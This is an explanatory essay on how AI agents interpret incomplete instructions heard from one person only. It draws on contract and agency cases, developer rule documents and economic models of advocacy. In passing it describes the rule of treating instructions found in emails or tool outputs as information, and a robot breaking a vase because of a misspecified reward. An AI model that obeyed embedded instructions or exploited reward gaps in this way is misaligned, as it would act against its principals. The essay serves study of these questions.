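# One-sided evidence in AI interpretation of instructions: what the adversarial process supplies and what could replace it

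## What evidence does a court hear, and what does an AI see?

One-sided evidence is evidence that one interested party selected or supplied and that nobody else can add to or contest. It has become a practical problem for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as sending mail or cancelling an order. Agents act on short instructions in ordinary language that rarely cover every case, so they have to work out what the person meant, usually from that person's own words and whatever records they can open. Courts have long done similar work on contracts, but a court normally hears two opposing parties, who each find and present evidence and attack the other's account before a neutral judge. Lawyers call this the adversarial process. It is an open question how much of a court's reliability comes from this process, and whether anything can replace it when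 an agent has heard only one person.

### Why the words run out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws on several decades of law and economics to explain why people leave things out of contracts. The parties may fail to imagine a situation, or decide that drafting for it would cost more than it is worth. They may drop a condition because no court could verify whether it had occurred. They may also leave a gap deliberately because they expect to renegotiate once they know more, or one of them may keep quiet about a missing term because raising it would give away something valuable. Even a contract that looks complete can have gaps. In the paper's example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane wipes out the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

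Instructions are shorter than contracts and people write them faster. Suppose a purchasing manager tells an AI agent to "cancel the supplier contracts we no longer use before the quarter ends". The manager could mean every supplier without an order in the last 90 days (Reading A) or only the suppliers that the firm will not need again (Reading B). The two readings give the same answer for most suppliers, but they differ for a seasonal supplier that the firm doesn't use for months and then depends on. The agent would cancel that supplier's contract under Reading A and keep it under Reading B.

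### Interpretation and gap-filling

Lawyers distinguish interpreting a contract from filling its gaps. Both are covered in the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and scholars. Section 200 defines interpretation as ascertaining the meaning of a promise or agreement. Section 204 covers gap-filling. If the parties made a binding bargain but never agreed on an essential term, the court supplies one that is "reasonable in the circumstances" (both sections are reprinted in Open Casebook's *Interpretation*). For example, if a contract for goods has no price, the buyer owes a reasonable price at the time of delivery.

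American courts were once much less willing to do this. *Restatement Second* (Speidel, 1982) traces the change. Samuel Williston, who led the drafting of the first Restatement, held that an agreement to settle the price later created no legal obligation, since either side could refuse to agree. Arthur Corbin, an adviser on both Restatements, thought a court should first ask whether the parties meant to be bound and, if they did, try to fill the gap with reasonable market terms. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that American states enact, adopted Corbin's view for sales of goods. Section 204, new in the second Restatement, then stated the principle for contracts generally.

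In the supplier case, deciding what "no longer use" means is interpretation. Deciding whether to cancel a contract that carries a large termination fee, when the manager never thought about fees, is gap-filling. The distinction is blurry, as the Restatement's commentary notes, but the two tasks require different facts. A court interpreting a term needs facts about the particular parties and what they had in mind. Filling a gap requires knowing what is reasonable, and under the commentary, the court should look to community standards of fairness and policy rather than guess what bargain the parties would have struck.

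### What a court may consult

Extrinsic evidence is evidence of meaning from outside the text. Sections 202 and 203 of the Restatement govern its use, together with section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which Vermont enacted as Vermont General Assembly's *Course of performance, course of dealing, and usage of trade*. A court can draw on:

- the text, read as a whole and alongside any other writing from the same transaction;
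- the circumstances in which the parties made the agreement, including their negotiations;
- course of performance, meaning how the parties have carried out this contract since signing it;
- course of dealing, meaning how they behaved in earlier transactions with each other;
- usage of trade, meaning a practice so regular in a place or line of business that people there expect others to follow it.

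Trade usage can override a number's ordinary meaning. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a contract for horsemeat scraps requires "minimum 50% protein", but both parties know that the trade treats 49.5 per cent as equivalent, so 49.5 per cent satisfies the contract. Where the sources conflict and no reasonable reading reconciles them, express terms take priority, followed by course of performance, course of dealing and trade usage, in that order. If the parties adopted a document as their complete and final agreement, a court may not use earlier negotiations to supply a missing term, though it may consider them when deciding what would be reasonable.

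Several of these rules require a second party. One side's conduct becomes a course of performance only if the other side knew about it, had the chance to object and didn't. Courts give no weight to self-serving conduct by one party alone. A party who wants to rely on trade usage has to prove it as a fact and give the other side enough notice to prevent unfair surprise.

A New York case from 1960, *Frigaliment v. B.N.S. International Sales*, which Open Casebook also reprints, involved nearly all of these kinds of evidence. A Swiss importer ordered frozen chicken from a New York exporter, expecting young birds for frying, but the larger birds it received were stewing chickens. Judge Friendly had to decide what "chicken" meant. The exporter argued from the text, because the order called for government-inspected chicken and the federal inspection rules listed stewing birds as a class of chicken.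 It also argued from the negotiations. Its officer testified that he had asked the importer's go-between which kind the importer wanted and was told "any kind of chickens". The importer argued from trade usage, with three witnesses and published price quotations that separated "chicken" from "fowl". Friendly wrote that this material "would be impressive if there were nothing to the contrary", but the exporter had called three witnesses of its own and added government specifications and industry statistics. The importer had the burden of proving the narrower meaning, and it lost.

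### Who brings the evidence

The parties, not Friendly, found the poultry dealers, because gathering evidence is the parties' job in an American court. Before trial, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. At trial, each side calls its own witnesses and cross-examines the other's, and the judge or jury decides mostly on what the two sides present.

Parties present the evidence that helps their own case. In *Joyner v. Adams* (1987), a North Carolina lease dispute, neither party had any reason to present the other's evidence. The landowner claimed back rent because one lot still had no building on it at the deadline, and she produced three memoranda from the negotiations to show that the lease required finished buildings. The developer presented evidence that, in the local real estate market, a lot counts as "developed" once it has water and sewer lines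 and is ready for construction.

American judges call this division of labour the principle of party presentation, and the Supreme Court enforced it in *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020), a criminal case about an immigration consultant. The appeals court had set aside the two sides' arguments, invited three outside organisations to argue a constitutional question the defendant had never raised, and decided the case on that question. The Supreme Court unanimously threw the decision out. It held that courts "rely on the parties to frame the issues for decision" and act as neutral arbiters of what the parties present. It also called the principle "supple, not ironclad", so a judge may, for instance, correct a party's obvious miscalculation of a filing deadline.

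The alternative is the inquisitorial process, in which the decision-maker gathers the evidence for every side. Real legal systems mix the two. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted a 1960 comparison by the legal scholar Benjamin Kaplan, who wrote that the American system sets energetic lawyers against each other before a detached judge, while the German system trusts a more paternal judge who works with lawyers of "somewhat muted adversary zeal". The German judge has a larger role in the inquiry, but lawyers still represent both sides.

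### The comparison with AI

The comparison between incomplete contracts and instructions to an AI goes back to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and a legal scholar. Strictly, they compared contracts with reward functions, the formulas designers use to train AI systems by assigning a value to each action in each situation. They argued that designers misspecify reward functions for many of the same reasons that parties leave contracts incomplete, and that this misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

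"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" uses an example from earlier AI safety research. A robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. After training, a vase appears in its path. The reward function contains no penalty for breaking vases, so the robot knocks it over. A person hired on a contract that pays per box and doesn't mention vases would walk around it, because human contracts come with implied terms. Courts impose some of these terms through damages, and custom imposes others through a bad reputation or embarrassment. Employer and worker can both accept an incomplete contract because they expect a neutral and roughly predictable process to fill in the rest.

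Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed building AI that, like the worker, predicts which actions the surrounding community would condemn and counts that condemnation against those actions. They thought writing a fixed list of norms into the machine was as hopeless as writing a complete contract. For example, people might not care about the vase if the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, but if the vase is sacred, even the patients might care.

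The proposal carries over well to a language-model agent. A manager's instruction is more like a contract than a reward function is, because it is in words and leaves the reader to supply the rest. But the proposal concerns the norms that fill gaps, and a court interpreting a contract also depends on the evidence it hears. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield saw this but left "for another day" whether robots would need specialised legal institutions to resolve ambiguity for them. An agent that knew every commercial norm still would not know that a particular firm buys from a particular supplier every spring unless someone supplied that fact.

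### What the agent sees

An agent's counterpart to the trial record is its context, which is the text that its software has given the model, plus whatever the model can fetch with its tools. Some of that text is standing instructions. The company that trained the model sets general rules, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). The business that deploys the model adds its own, usually in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user types anything. Anthropic's *Claude new constitution*, which announced the document governing the company's model Claude, counts Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on the model, and the end users as "principals" whom Claude serves.

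These layers determine who may overrule whom. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every instruction has a level of authority, and that the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one when two conflict. This ranking resolves conflicts between commands, whereas contract law ranks express terms over trade usage as evidence of what a single agreement means. OpenAI's ranking gives little help with one ambiguous command from a person who has every right to give it. OpenAI concedes that its overarching goals are "too broad to dictate specific actions in complex scenarios".

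For the supplier case, then, the agent depends on the rest of its context.

| What the agent sees | Who chose it | In the supplier case |
|---|---|---|
| General rules of conduct | The company that trained the model | Nothing about suppliers |
| System prompt | The business that deployed the agent | The agent's job and its limits |
| The instruction | The purchasing manager | "Cancel the supplier contracts we no longer use before the quarter ends" |
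| The conversation | The manager, and the agent in its replies | Nothing that defines "no longer use" |
| Files and mail | Whoever set the agent's access; the agent picks what to open within it | The order ledger and the manager's mail |
| Memory from earlier sessions | The agent's software, from past work | Nothing about these suppliers |
| Tools | Whoever configured the agent | The means to search those records and send cancellations |

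Unlike an American judge, the agent can search the ledger on its own initiative, as an inquisitorial judge might, but only within the access somebody has granted it. No one listed in the table had the task of finding evidence against the manager's instruction or the agent's first reading of it.

The AI cannot see one relevant document, the operations department's plan to reorder from a seasonal supplier in spring, because it does not appear in the ledger or the manager's mail. Under Reading B, the plan settles whether the supplier's contract qualifies, since the firm will need this supplier again. Under Reading A, the contract qualifies regardless of the plan, because the supplier has had no order in 90 days. But the plan makes Reading A seem less like something the manager could have wanted.

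The records that the agent does hold favor Reading A. A ledger of past orders is enough to apply Reading A to every supplier, down to the day. Applying Reading B requires knowing what the firm will buy next year, which the ledger doesn't show.

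## Whose side is missing when only one person gives the instruction?

Perhaps nobody's side is missing. A contract records what two parties with opposed interests agreed, and neither can settle its meaning alone, so a court has to hear both. The importer in *Frigaliment* may well have wanted young birds, but the judge had to decide what the exporter had agreed to sell. An instruction, by contrast, expresses one person's will. If the purchasing manager and her AI differ over what she meant by "no longer use", she is right. She is the best witness to what she meant, and she is already present, so a second party could only tell the AI what somebody else would have preferred her to say.

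### The support from agency law

Agency law gives this objection considerable support, because courts have long used it to deal with orders from a single principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which a principal and an agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent in these cases is a person or a firm, such as an auctioneer or a bank.

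Section 2.02 of that Restatement, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), sets the limits of the agent's authority. The agent may do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, along with anything "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Both depend on what the agent reasonably understands when deciding how to act. If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the agent must read the word as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context, the circumstances the agent has notice of, and the agent's duty of loyalty to the principal.

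The phrase "necessary or incidental" fills some gaps in instructions, much as gap-filling does in contracts. A driver hired to take a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, even if nobody mentioned it. But in *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina* (2018), a court held that an attorney hired for tax and estate planning had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement that came with a hospital's admission form. In both cases, the agent's authority depends on what the principal hired the agent to achieve, which the agent can work out without hearing from an opponent.

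The leading English case on ambiguous orders is *Ireland v Livingston*, decided by the House of Lords in 1872. A merchant had ordered 500 tons of sugar from agents in Mauritius, with 50 tons either way "of no moment", then refused the roughly 400 tons they shipped. The agents won because they had acted in good faith on a fair reading of an ambiguous order. In the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, Lord Leggatt (2023) restated the rule that an agent who honestly and reasonably understands an instruction in a particular sense, and acts on that understanding, does not break the contract with the principal.

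The agent's reliance on that understanding has to be reasonable too. In *European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank (No 2)* (1983), Robert Goff, then an appeal judge, accepted that an agent will normally expect to act on instructions without further discussion. But if the ambiguity is "patent on the face of the document" and time permits, he wrote, it may well be right for the agent to have the principal clear it up first. He added that modern communications strengthened the point.

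The same duty can cover an apparent slip. In *Hilton v Westminster Bank* (1926), a customer telegraphed his bank to stop a cheque. He gave the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid the cheque. The Court of Appeal held that the bank should have sought clarification of the mismatch. The House of Lords disagreed on the facts, though it did not doubt that the bank owed a duty of care. In both cases, the person the agent might have needed to consult was the principal.

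In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) suggest using legal concepts as a structural blueprint for AI systems. Their examples from agency law include its careful limits on an agent's authority and the duty agents sometimes have to seek clarification. They acknowledge that AI systems do not currently count as legal actors, so they are suggesting that developers copy the structure of the rules, whether or not the rules apply.

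### Why a protected agent can still be wrong

The objection is right that the manager's word on her own meaning outranks anyone else's. But the agency cases mostly decide who bears the loss after a misunderstanding, and an agent who misread the order can still escape the loss. The Supreme Court of Louisiana made this explicit in 1851. Gove had sent money to pay a particular draft, and the recipient used it to pay other debts that Gove owed. The court was willing to concede that Gove's instructions fairly conveyed what he intended, but they could also be read the recipient's way, and the court thought it unnecessary to decide which reading should have controlled.

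That rule makes sense between two people who could each lose money. A broker who had to pay for every honest misreading would charge more or refuse vague orders, and the principal is usually the one who could have written the order more clearly. An AI has no money at stake. The manager wants the right reading from it, and it doesn't help her much to learn in spring that the wrong one was reasonable.

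Reasonableness also depends on what the agent can see. Section 2.02 refers to circumstances of which the agent has notice, so an AI that has never seen the operations department's reorder plan could reasonably adopt Reading A and still be wrong. If its ledger goes back several years and shows an order every spring, the AI arguably does have notice, and Reading A is harder to defend. Goff's advice has a similar limit, since he was discussing an ambiguity that anyone could see in the document. "No longer use" seems clear until someone thinks of a supplier that the firm uses for one season a year, so a one-sided record can hide the ambiguity as well as the evidence that would resolve it.

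The manager is the best witness to what she meant, but she may also never have thought about seasonal suppliers. If so, she had no intention about them for the AI to discover, and the AI is filling a gap. Section 2.02 then directs the agent to the principal's objectives. The manager presumably wants to stop paying for contracts that don't benefit the firm, but the people who use the supplies may know better than she does whether a given contract benefits it.

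The manager is also acting for the firm, since she is spending its money and ending its contracts, so her instruction may not express the firm's will. English courts have dealt with this problem in cases about banks that took orders from a dishonest company officer. In *Singularis v Daiwa* (2017), the officer was the company's sole shareholder, chairman, president and treasurer, and nobody else could authorise payments from the account. The judge still held the company's bank negligent for paying out on his orders without proper inquiry, because there were obvious signs that he was defrauding the company. Leggatt explains such cases on the basis that someone who acts for a principal has authority only to act honestly in the principal's interests.

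The manager is honest, so her authority is not in doubt. But *Singularis* shows that a company's side can be missing even when the only person entitled to speak for it is giving the orders. An honest manager can also depart from the firm's wishes if she does not know what another department has planned.

### Who could contest Reading A?

A person might contest Reading A because the manager meant something else, or because carrying out her instruction would be a bad idea. *Philipp* is an unusually clear example of the difference. In 2018, fraudsters persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to have Barclays send £700,000 from her account to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The bank phoned her before each of the two payments, and she confirmed both. A police officer had already warned the couple that she believed someone was defrauding them, but the police did not contact the bank until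 after both payments.

If the officer had reached the bank sooner, she could have given it an excellent reason not to carry out Mrs Philipp's instruction, but she could not have clarified what the instruction meant, because the amounts and recipients were already plain. Leggatt held that the bank had no duty to Mrs Philipp to act on such a reason. When an instruction is unclear or leaves a bank a choice about how to proceed, the bank must take care in interpreting it and carrying it out. When a valid payment order is clear, the bank must pay, and whether the payment is wise is the customer's concern.

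This rule applies to current accounts, and it is stricter than most people would want for an assistant. Leggatt noted that a bank could agree to different terms, and that Parliament had just provided for compulsory reimbursement of some victims of this kind of fraud. Still, it helps to know which of the two grounds a missing person's evidence bears on. The manager's instruction doesn't specify which suppliers she meant, so even under the banking rule the AI would have to interpret it carefully. Three people could give it reasons to doubt Reading A.

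The first person to consider is a colleague with equal authority, such as the head of operations, whose department wrote the spring reorder plan. If he told the AI to keep the seasonal supplier, the AI would have to decide whether to carry out the manager's competing order, but his order would not be evidence of what she meant. His department's plan, however, would help the AI interpret her instruction. She wrote "contracts *we* no longer use", and "we" most naturally means the firm, including operations. What operations intends to buy is therefore evidence of whether the firm has stopped using the supplier, in the sense Reading B gives those words. His opinion of what the manager intended would count for much less, unless they had discussed it.

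The supplier wants to keep the contract, but that is not evidence of what the manager meant. Most of what the supplier could say would be about how to carry out the instruction, such as that the contract requires notice or that cancelling would trigger a fee. But the supplier might also have a letter from last autumn in which someone at the firm asked it to reserve capacity for the spring. That letter would support Reading B, and the AI would not have a copy if the firm's copy were in an account the AI cannot open.

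The supplier's reliance on a cancellation can also make a mistake harder to undo. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, which Leggatt describes, a principal who leads an outsider to believe that an agent has authority cannot later deny it if the outsider reasonably relied on that belief. If courts treat cancellations by a company's AI the same way, the company could not undo one merely by showing that the AI had misread the manager's instruction.

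The manager could object when spring comes and the supplier has gone. The nature of her objection depends on what she had in mind when she gave the instruction. If she had always thought of seasonal suppliers as suppliers the firm uses, the AI misread her, and her complaint is about meaning. If she wanted a 90-day rule and now regrets it, the AI read her correctly, and she is in something like Mrs Philipp's position. If she had never considered the point, she is complaining about how the AI filled a gap. She may not be able to say which of these is true, because by spring she knows how things turned out. A court applying section 2.02 would avoid this difficulty by looking at what the agent reasonably understood when it acted. If an AI deciding whether to send the cancellation predicts that she would be appalled, it still has reason to suspect that Reading A misses her purpose.

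### What the developers' rules say

AI developers have written rules for conflicts between people who give instructions. Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, a business deploying Claude can give several users in one conversation different authority, so one might direct a project's design while another controls its budget. If the business's own instructions conflict, Claude should lean towards the more cautious one. If the business and a user want different things, Claude should generally side with the business, but there are limits, including one on significant harm to third parties.

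OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec relies mainly on its ranking of authority. When two instructions are at the same level, the later one supersedes the earlier. That works well when one person changes her mind, but with two colleagues of equal rank, it would let whoever wrote last decide. Anthropic's approach fits an office better, if someone has told the AI who is in charge of what. Under either document, though, the AI can apply the rule only to a conflict it can see, and it can't see this one because the head of operations has not written anything.

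Both documents also cover people who give no instructions, or who try to give them without authority. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to treat instructions from such people as information rather than commands. It also asks Claude to keep their interests in mind, for example by being honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing that side, and tells it not to harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf. The Model Spec gives no default authority to instructions in quoted text, attached files or tool outputs, and also has the model treat them as information.

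Suppose the AI finds an email from the seasonal supplier that reads "Do not cancel, you asked us to hold capacity for April". Under both documents, "Do not cancel" has no force as an order, but the rest is a factual claim that the AI can weigh and check, and it bears directly on what the firm will need. The AI can therefore consider a third party's evidence without having to follow its instructions, which seems right. The protections against harm mostly limit what the AI may do to outsiders, so they apply to how it carries out an instruction. They would do little to prevent a lawful, polite cancellation that rests on a misreading.

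### When a missing side matters

The missing side is anyone who has not been heard and who would dispute the interpretation being considered or knows facts that count against it. When an instruction covers several suppliers, there can be a missing side for some of them and not for others.

| Case | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No side is missing | The AI has heard everyone who could dispute the reading or who holds facts against it | The manager has added that she means every supplier without an order in 90 days, seasonal ones included |
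| A side is missing but harmless | Hearing it would not change what the AI does, or the AI can easily reverse the step | A supplier of parts for a discontinued product would like to keep its contract |
| A side is missing and matters | Hearing it would change what the AI does, and the step is hard to reverse | Operations plans to reorder from the seasonal supplier in spring |

The manager's clarification in the first example settles what her instruction means, but the head of operations could still think the policy foolish. He would then be objecting only to carrying out the instruction. A good assistant might well mention the risk to her before acting, though the banking rule in *Philipp* would not require it to.

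The two readings agree on most of the manager's suppliers, so those suppliers probably belong in the harmless group. The discontinued-parts supplier has a real interest in its contract and would no doubt argue for it, but it has no fact that would take it off the list. A reversible step can make even a serious disagreement harmless for a while. If the AI only drafts a list of cancellations for the manager to approve, a wrong entry does no damage until somebody sends that cancellation.

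The AI will find it hard to tell whether a missing side matters, since the answer may be in a document it cannot see. Its confidence in Reading A is a poor guide, because the records it holds favour that reading. A better check is to apply both readings to each supplier. Where both clearly lead to cancellation, an argument for Reading B would change nothing. For the seasonal supplier, the AI cannot apply Reading B without asking somebody outside the conversation. It can notice this without having seen the plan, but only if it has thought of Reading B.

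## What does an opposing party add to the interpreter's evidence?

An opposing party would have raised Reading B, because Reading A would have cost it something. If the seasonal supplier could appear before the AI as a party appears before a court, it would contest the meaning of "no longer use". It would also do other work that the AI now has to do alone or go without. An opponent:

- searches for contrary facts, as the supplier would by going through its files for last autumn's letter about spring capacity;
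- forces disclosure, by demanding documents that the other side holds and might prefer to keep to itself;
- tests testimony, by asking witnesses the questions that the side calling them would rather avoid;
- states the rival reading, so that the interpreter knows which possibilities the evidence has to separate;
- makes silence informative, because if somebody with a reason to look for contrary evidence has looked and found none, there is probably less of it to find.

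An opposing party brings in facts by searching for them and forcing disclosure. It also adds an argument by stating the rival reading, which may need no new facts. By testing testimony, it changes how much weight a fact deserves, and an informative silence lets the interpreter draw a conclusion from evidence that didn't turn up.

### What each side brought in *Frigaliment*

Friendly (1960), in *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. Int'l Sales Corp*, explained what he made of each piece of evidence on the word "chicken". In the first of two contracts, the exporter sold the importer 75,000 pounds of the disputed larger birds, weighing 2½ to 3 pounds each, at 33 cents a pound, and 25,000 pounds of smaller birds.

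| Issue | What the importer (the buyer) brought | What the exporter (the seller) brought |
|---|---|---|
| The contract's words | The smaller birds had to be young, so the larger ones did too | The contract called for government-inspected chicken, and the federal regulations class stewing birds as chicken |
| The negotiations | Cables in German that used the English word "chicken", because the German "Huhn" includes stewing birds | Its officer's testimony that the importer's go-between wanted "any kind of chickens" and agreed that the cable meant "Huhn" |
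| Trade usage | Three witnesses, and published price quotations that separated "chicken" from "fowl" | Three witnesses, federal purchasing specifications, industry statistics, and proof that it was new to the trade |
| Price | 33 cents was closer to the price of young birds than to the price of stewing birds | At 33 cents, it would have lost money on young birds |
| Conduct after delivery | Cables protesting as soon as the first shipment arrived | The importer let the second shipment go ahead, and delivered some of the larger birds in Europe as "poulets" |

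The search for contrary facts mattered most on trade usage. The exporter found Weininger, who ran a poultry plant in New Jersey and testified that chicken is "everything except a goose, a duck, and a turkey". It also found a food inspector who went by the government's classes. The importer had no reason to look for either man. If the exporter had hired a lawyer, searched the trade and still produced no witness, Friendly could reasonably have inferred that the trade agreed with the importer. He could have inferred very little from the lack of a witness if the exporter had never appeared.

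Two of the importer's trade witnesses gave testimony that was weakened by their own business dealings. Strasser, who bought for a chain of Swiss cooperatives, said he would understand "chicken" to mean a broiler, which is a young bird. But in his own orders he wrote "broiler" for young birds and "fowl" for older ones. Niesielowski, whose company had supplied the exporter's stewing birds, testified that "chicken" did not include them. Yet when the exporter had asked him for "chickens", he had asked whether it wanted fowl or frying chickens. Friendly does not record who drew out these facts, but the exporter had the stronger reason to ask.

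The importer tested the exporter's evidence in the same way. Ernest Bauer, the exporter's secretary, had testified in a pretrial deposition in March 1959. The importer argued that at trial he changed his account of what the go-between, Stovicek, had told him. Friendly took this seriously, because by then Bauer no longer had to fear that Stovicek would contradict him. Friendly read the deposition and was not convinced that the two accounts conflicted. The challenge failed, but it gave him a reason to trust Bauer that he would not otherwise have had.

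The exporter's argument about price needed almost no new facts. The exporter said the importer must have known the market and could not have expected young birds at 33 cents a pound. Nobody seriously disputed that young birds of the larger size cost 35 to 37 cents in late April 1957. At those prices, filling the first contract with young birds would have cost the exporter $1,500 to $3,000 more than it received. By using stewing birds at 30 cents, it made $2,250. Friendly agreed that the importer must have expected the seller to make some profit. A judge could have known all these prices and still missed their bearing on the meaning of "chicken" if nobody had pointed it out.

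The exporter also made weak arguments, which the importer rebutted. The exporter treated the importer's decision to let the second shipment go ahead as a concession, but the importer's cables showed that it had kept insisting on the chickens it believed it had ordered. Friendly gave the exporter's argument no weight in deciding what the word meant.

### The same case without the exporter

If the judge had heard only the importer, he would still have had the contract and the dictionaries, which give both meanings of "chicken". He could also have rejected the importer's argument about the birds' sizes without the seller's help, since his answer relied on common sense. He reasoned that a seller could fill an order for apples of two sizes with two different kinds of apple.

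Without the exporter's evidence, the rest of the importer's case would have looked much stronger. Friendly wrote that Bauer's testimony "largely drained away" whatever force the argument from the German cables might have had. He thought the importer's material on trade usage would have been impressive if unopposed. The legal test might also have been easier to meet. New York law bound a newcomer to a trade usage only if the newcomer knew of it or the usage was so universal and notorious that the court could presume knowledge. The exporter had shown that it was new to the poultry trade in 1957. Without that evidence, the judge might well have assumed that the exporter was an experienced poultry dealer who knew the usage.

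He could have worked out part of the exporter's case on his own. The regulations were public, and the words "Government Inspected" in the contract pointed to them. Market prices were available too. But Bauer's conversation with Stovicek was private, and a judge reading the importer's documents would have had no hint of it. A diligent and imaginative interpreter can therefore supply some of what an opponent would, especially arguments and public facts, but not a private fact that nobody has told it to look for.

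Without the exporter's evidence, the importer's case would have been far stronger, though it might still have failed to meet its burden of proof. The exporter's evidence made the case much closer to even, but it did not prove that both parties used "chicken" to mean any kind of chicken. Friendly found it unnecessary to decide what the importer had privately intended. A court has to rule for one side, so it uses the burden of proof to settle such cases, whereas an AI in the same position can ask the manager what she meant.

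The two opposing parties did not produce all the evidence. The judge had to decide without Stovicek, who could have confirmed or denied Bauer's account.

### Fuller on judging too soon

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, thought that opposing parties protect a judge from his own haste. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, Fuller (1978) argued that adjudication lets the people it affects take part in a particular way, by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments for a decision in their favour, and that anything that weakens their participation weakens the decision. He rejected the view that the essence of adjudication is the office of judge. On that view, it wouldn't matter if a litigant offered no argument or agreed to let the judge throw dice.

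He then described what tends to happen without opposing advocates. Early in a case, the evidence seems to form a familiar pattern, and the judge labels the case before hearing the rest. That provisional guess becomes a conclusion as the judge remembers the evidence that fits and overlooks what doesn't. When two advocates each insist on a different pattern, the case stays open long enough for the judge to explore it.

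A judge could try to argue both sides to himself, but Fuller doubted that one person could do this well, because each role interferes with the others. The judge would have to make the best case for each party with an advocate's commitment, and then distrust both of his own arguments.

The supplier case follows Fuller's pattern closely. The AI opens a ledger of orders, and the suppliers fall neatly into active and inactive. "Inactive" is a ready-made label, and it sounds close enough to "no longer use" that the AI may stop looking for another meaning. By the time it drafts the cancellations, the AI may no longer recognize that Reading A is an interpretation.

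Fuller assumes that the interpreter settles too early and that hearing a committed advocate for the other side corrects this. Both are psychological claims that experiments on human judgement have tested. If he is right, the advocate needs no personal stake in the outcome and no private information, because the benefit comes from keeping a second interpretation under consideration. Someone assigned to argue for Reading B could provide that benefit without having heard of the spring reorder plan.

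### When a sceptical decision-maker needs no opponent

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986) questioned whether a decision-maker needs competing parties to learn the facts. They studied parties who try to influence a decision by supplying verifiable information, so a party can stay silent but cannot get away with a false claim. Milgrom and Roberts found that a decision-maker who thinks strategically, and who knows enough about the relevant facts and the party's preferences, may learn everything from a single interested party.

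Suppose the owner of a machine wants to sell it and has an inspection certificate that grades it from 1 to 5, with every grade equally likely. The buyer knows that the certificate exists. If the owner doesn't show it, the buyer might guess the average grade, 3. But owners with a 4 or a 5 would then do better to show their certificates, so only owners with grades of 1 to 3 would stay silent. Once the buyer realises this, the buyer's guess for a silent owner falls to 2, and owners with a 3 start showing their certificates as well. Owners with a 2 then do the same. Only owners with a 1 have nothing to gain by showing theirs, so the buyer can treat silence as a 1 and learn every grade without a rival seller to expose what an owner hides.

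*Frigaliment* contains a small example of this kind of scepticism. Friendly cited a 1761 remark by the English judge Lord Mansfield suggesting that a court should not believe witnesses to a trade usage who cannot give instances of it. Such a witness wants the court to believe the usage exists, so he would mention any instances he knew of. His failure to do so counts against him.

The inference fails if the decision-maker does not know what the party might be hiding or which way the party wants the decision to go. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between parties is generally not enough to solve this problem if the decision-maker is unsophisticated or badly informed. For instance, two sellers of the same faulty product may both keep quiet about the fault. But competition can reduce or even eliminate the need for knowledge and sophistication when the parties' interests are sufficiently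 opposed, or when the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. An AI therefore gains little from hearing a second manager who has the same reasons to cut costs and has seen the same ledger.

Scepticism is even less useful when a principal leaves something out innocently. In the machine example, the buyer reasons that the owner would have shown a good certificate, so a hidden one must be bad. But the purchasing manager doesn't mention the spring reorder plan because she has never heard of it. She would also say nothing if operations had no plan, so her silence can't help the AI tell whether a plan exists.

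An AI that assumed the worst anyway would have to suppose that every supplier on the list had some undisclosed claim to stay, and it would never cancel anything. It is also unclear what "the worst" would mean here, since the manager is not trying to mislead the AI about her own wishes. The inference would make more sense if she knew about the plan and would earn a bonus for each contract she ended. She would then have a reason to keep the plan quiet, and the AI could learn something from her failure to rule it out. But most people who give an AI a careless instruction leave out the relevant fact because they have forgotten it, don't know it, or assume the AI already knows it, not because they are hiding it.

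### Why two advocates may search better than one investigator

If scepticism cannot uncover the missing fact, somebody has to look for it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why two advocates can do this better than one impartial investigator searching on behalf of both sides, even though the single investigator seems the natural and cheaper choice. The argument depends on two constraints: the decision-maker cannot see how hard anyone looks, and it can pay only according to the decision that results.

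Suppose a firm may raise a price, lower it, or leave it alone, and will change it only if the evidence points one way. Searching for evidence in either direction costs the searcher 1 and succeeds 30 per cent of the time. (The numbers are illustrative, and the set-up is simpler than the original model.) The firm should pay an investigator only when the price changes, because if it paid him for leaving the price alone, he could earn the money by doing nothing.

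That gives him little reason to search in both directions. If he finds evidence on both sides, the findings cancel out, the price doesn't change and he earns nothing. Searching in one direction gives him a 30 per cent chance of being paid. Searching in both raises it to 42 per cent, the chance that exactly one search succeeds. Because the second search adds only 12 percentage points, the firm must offer at least 8.33 (the search's cost of 1 divided by 0.12) to make it worthwhile. He then earns 3.5 on average for two searches that cost him 2.

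With two advocates, the firm pays one only if the price goes up and the other only if it goes down. Each is paid when his own search succeeds and his opponent's fails, which happens 21 per cent of the time. A fee of 4.76 then covers the cost of each search, and the firm pays 2 in total on average. The difference grows as evidence becomes easier to find. If each search succeeded 60 per cent of the time, searching in both directions would cut the investigator's chance of payment from 60 to 48 per cent, so no fee would persuade him to do it. He would also have an incentive to stop after his first success or hide whatever he found next.

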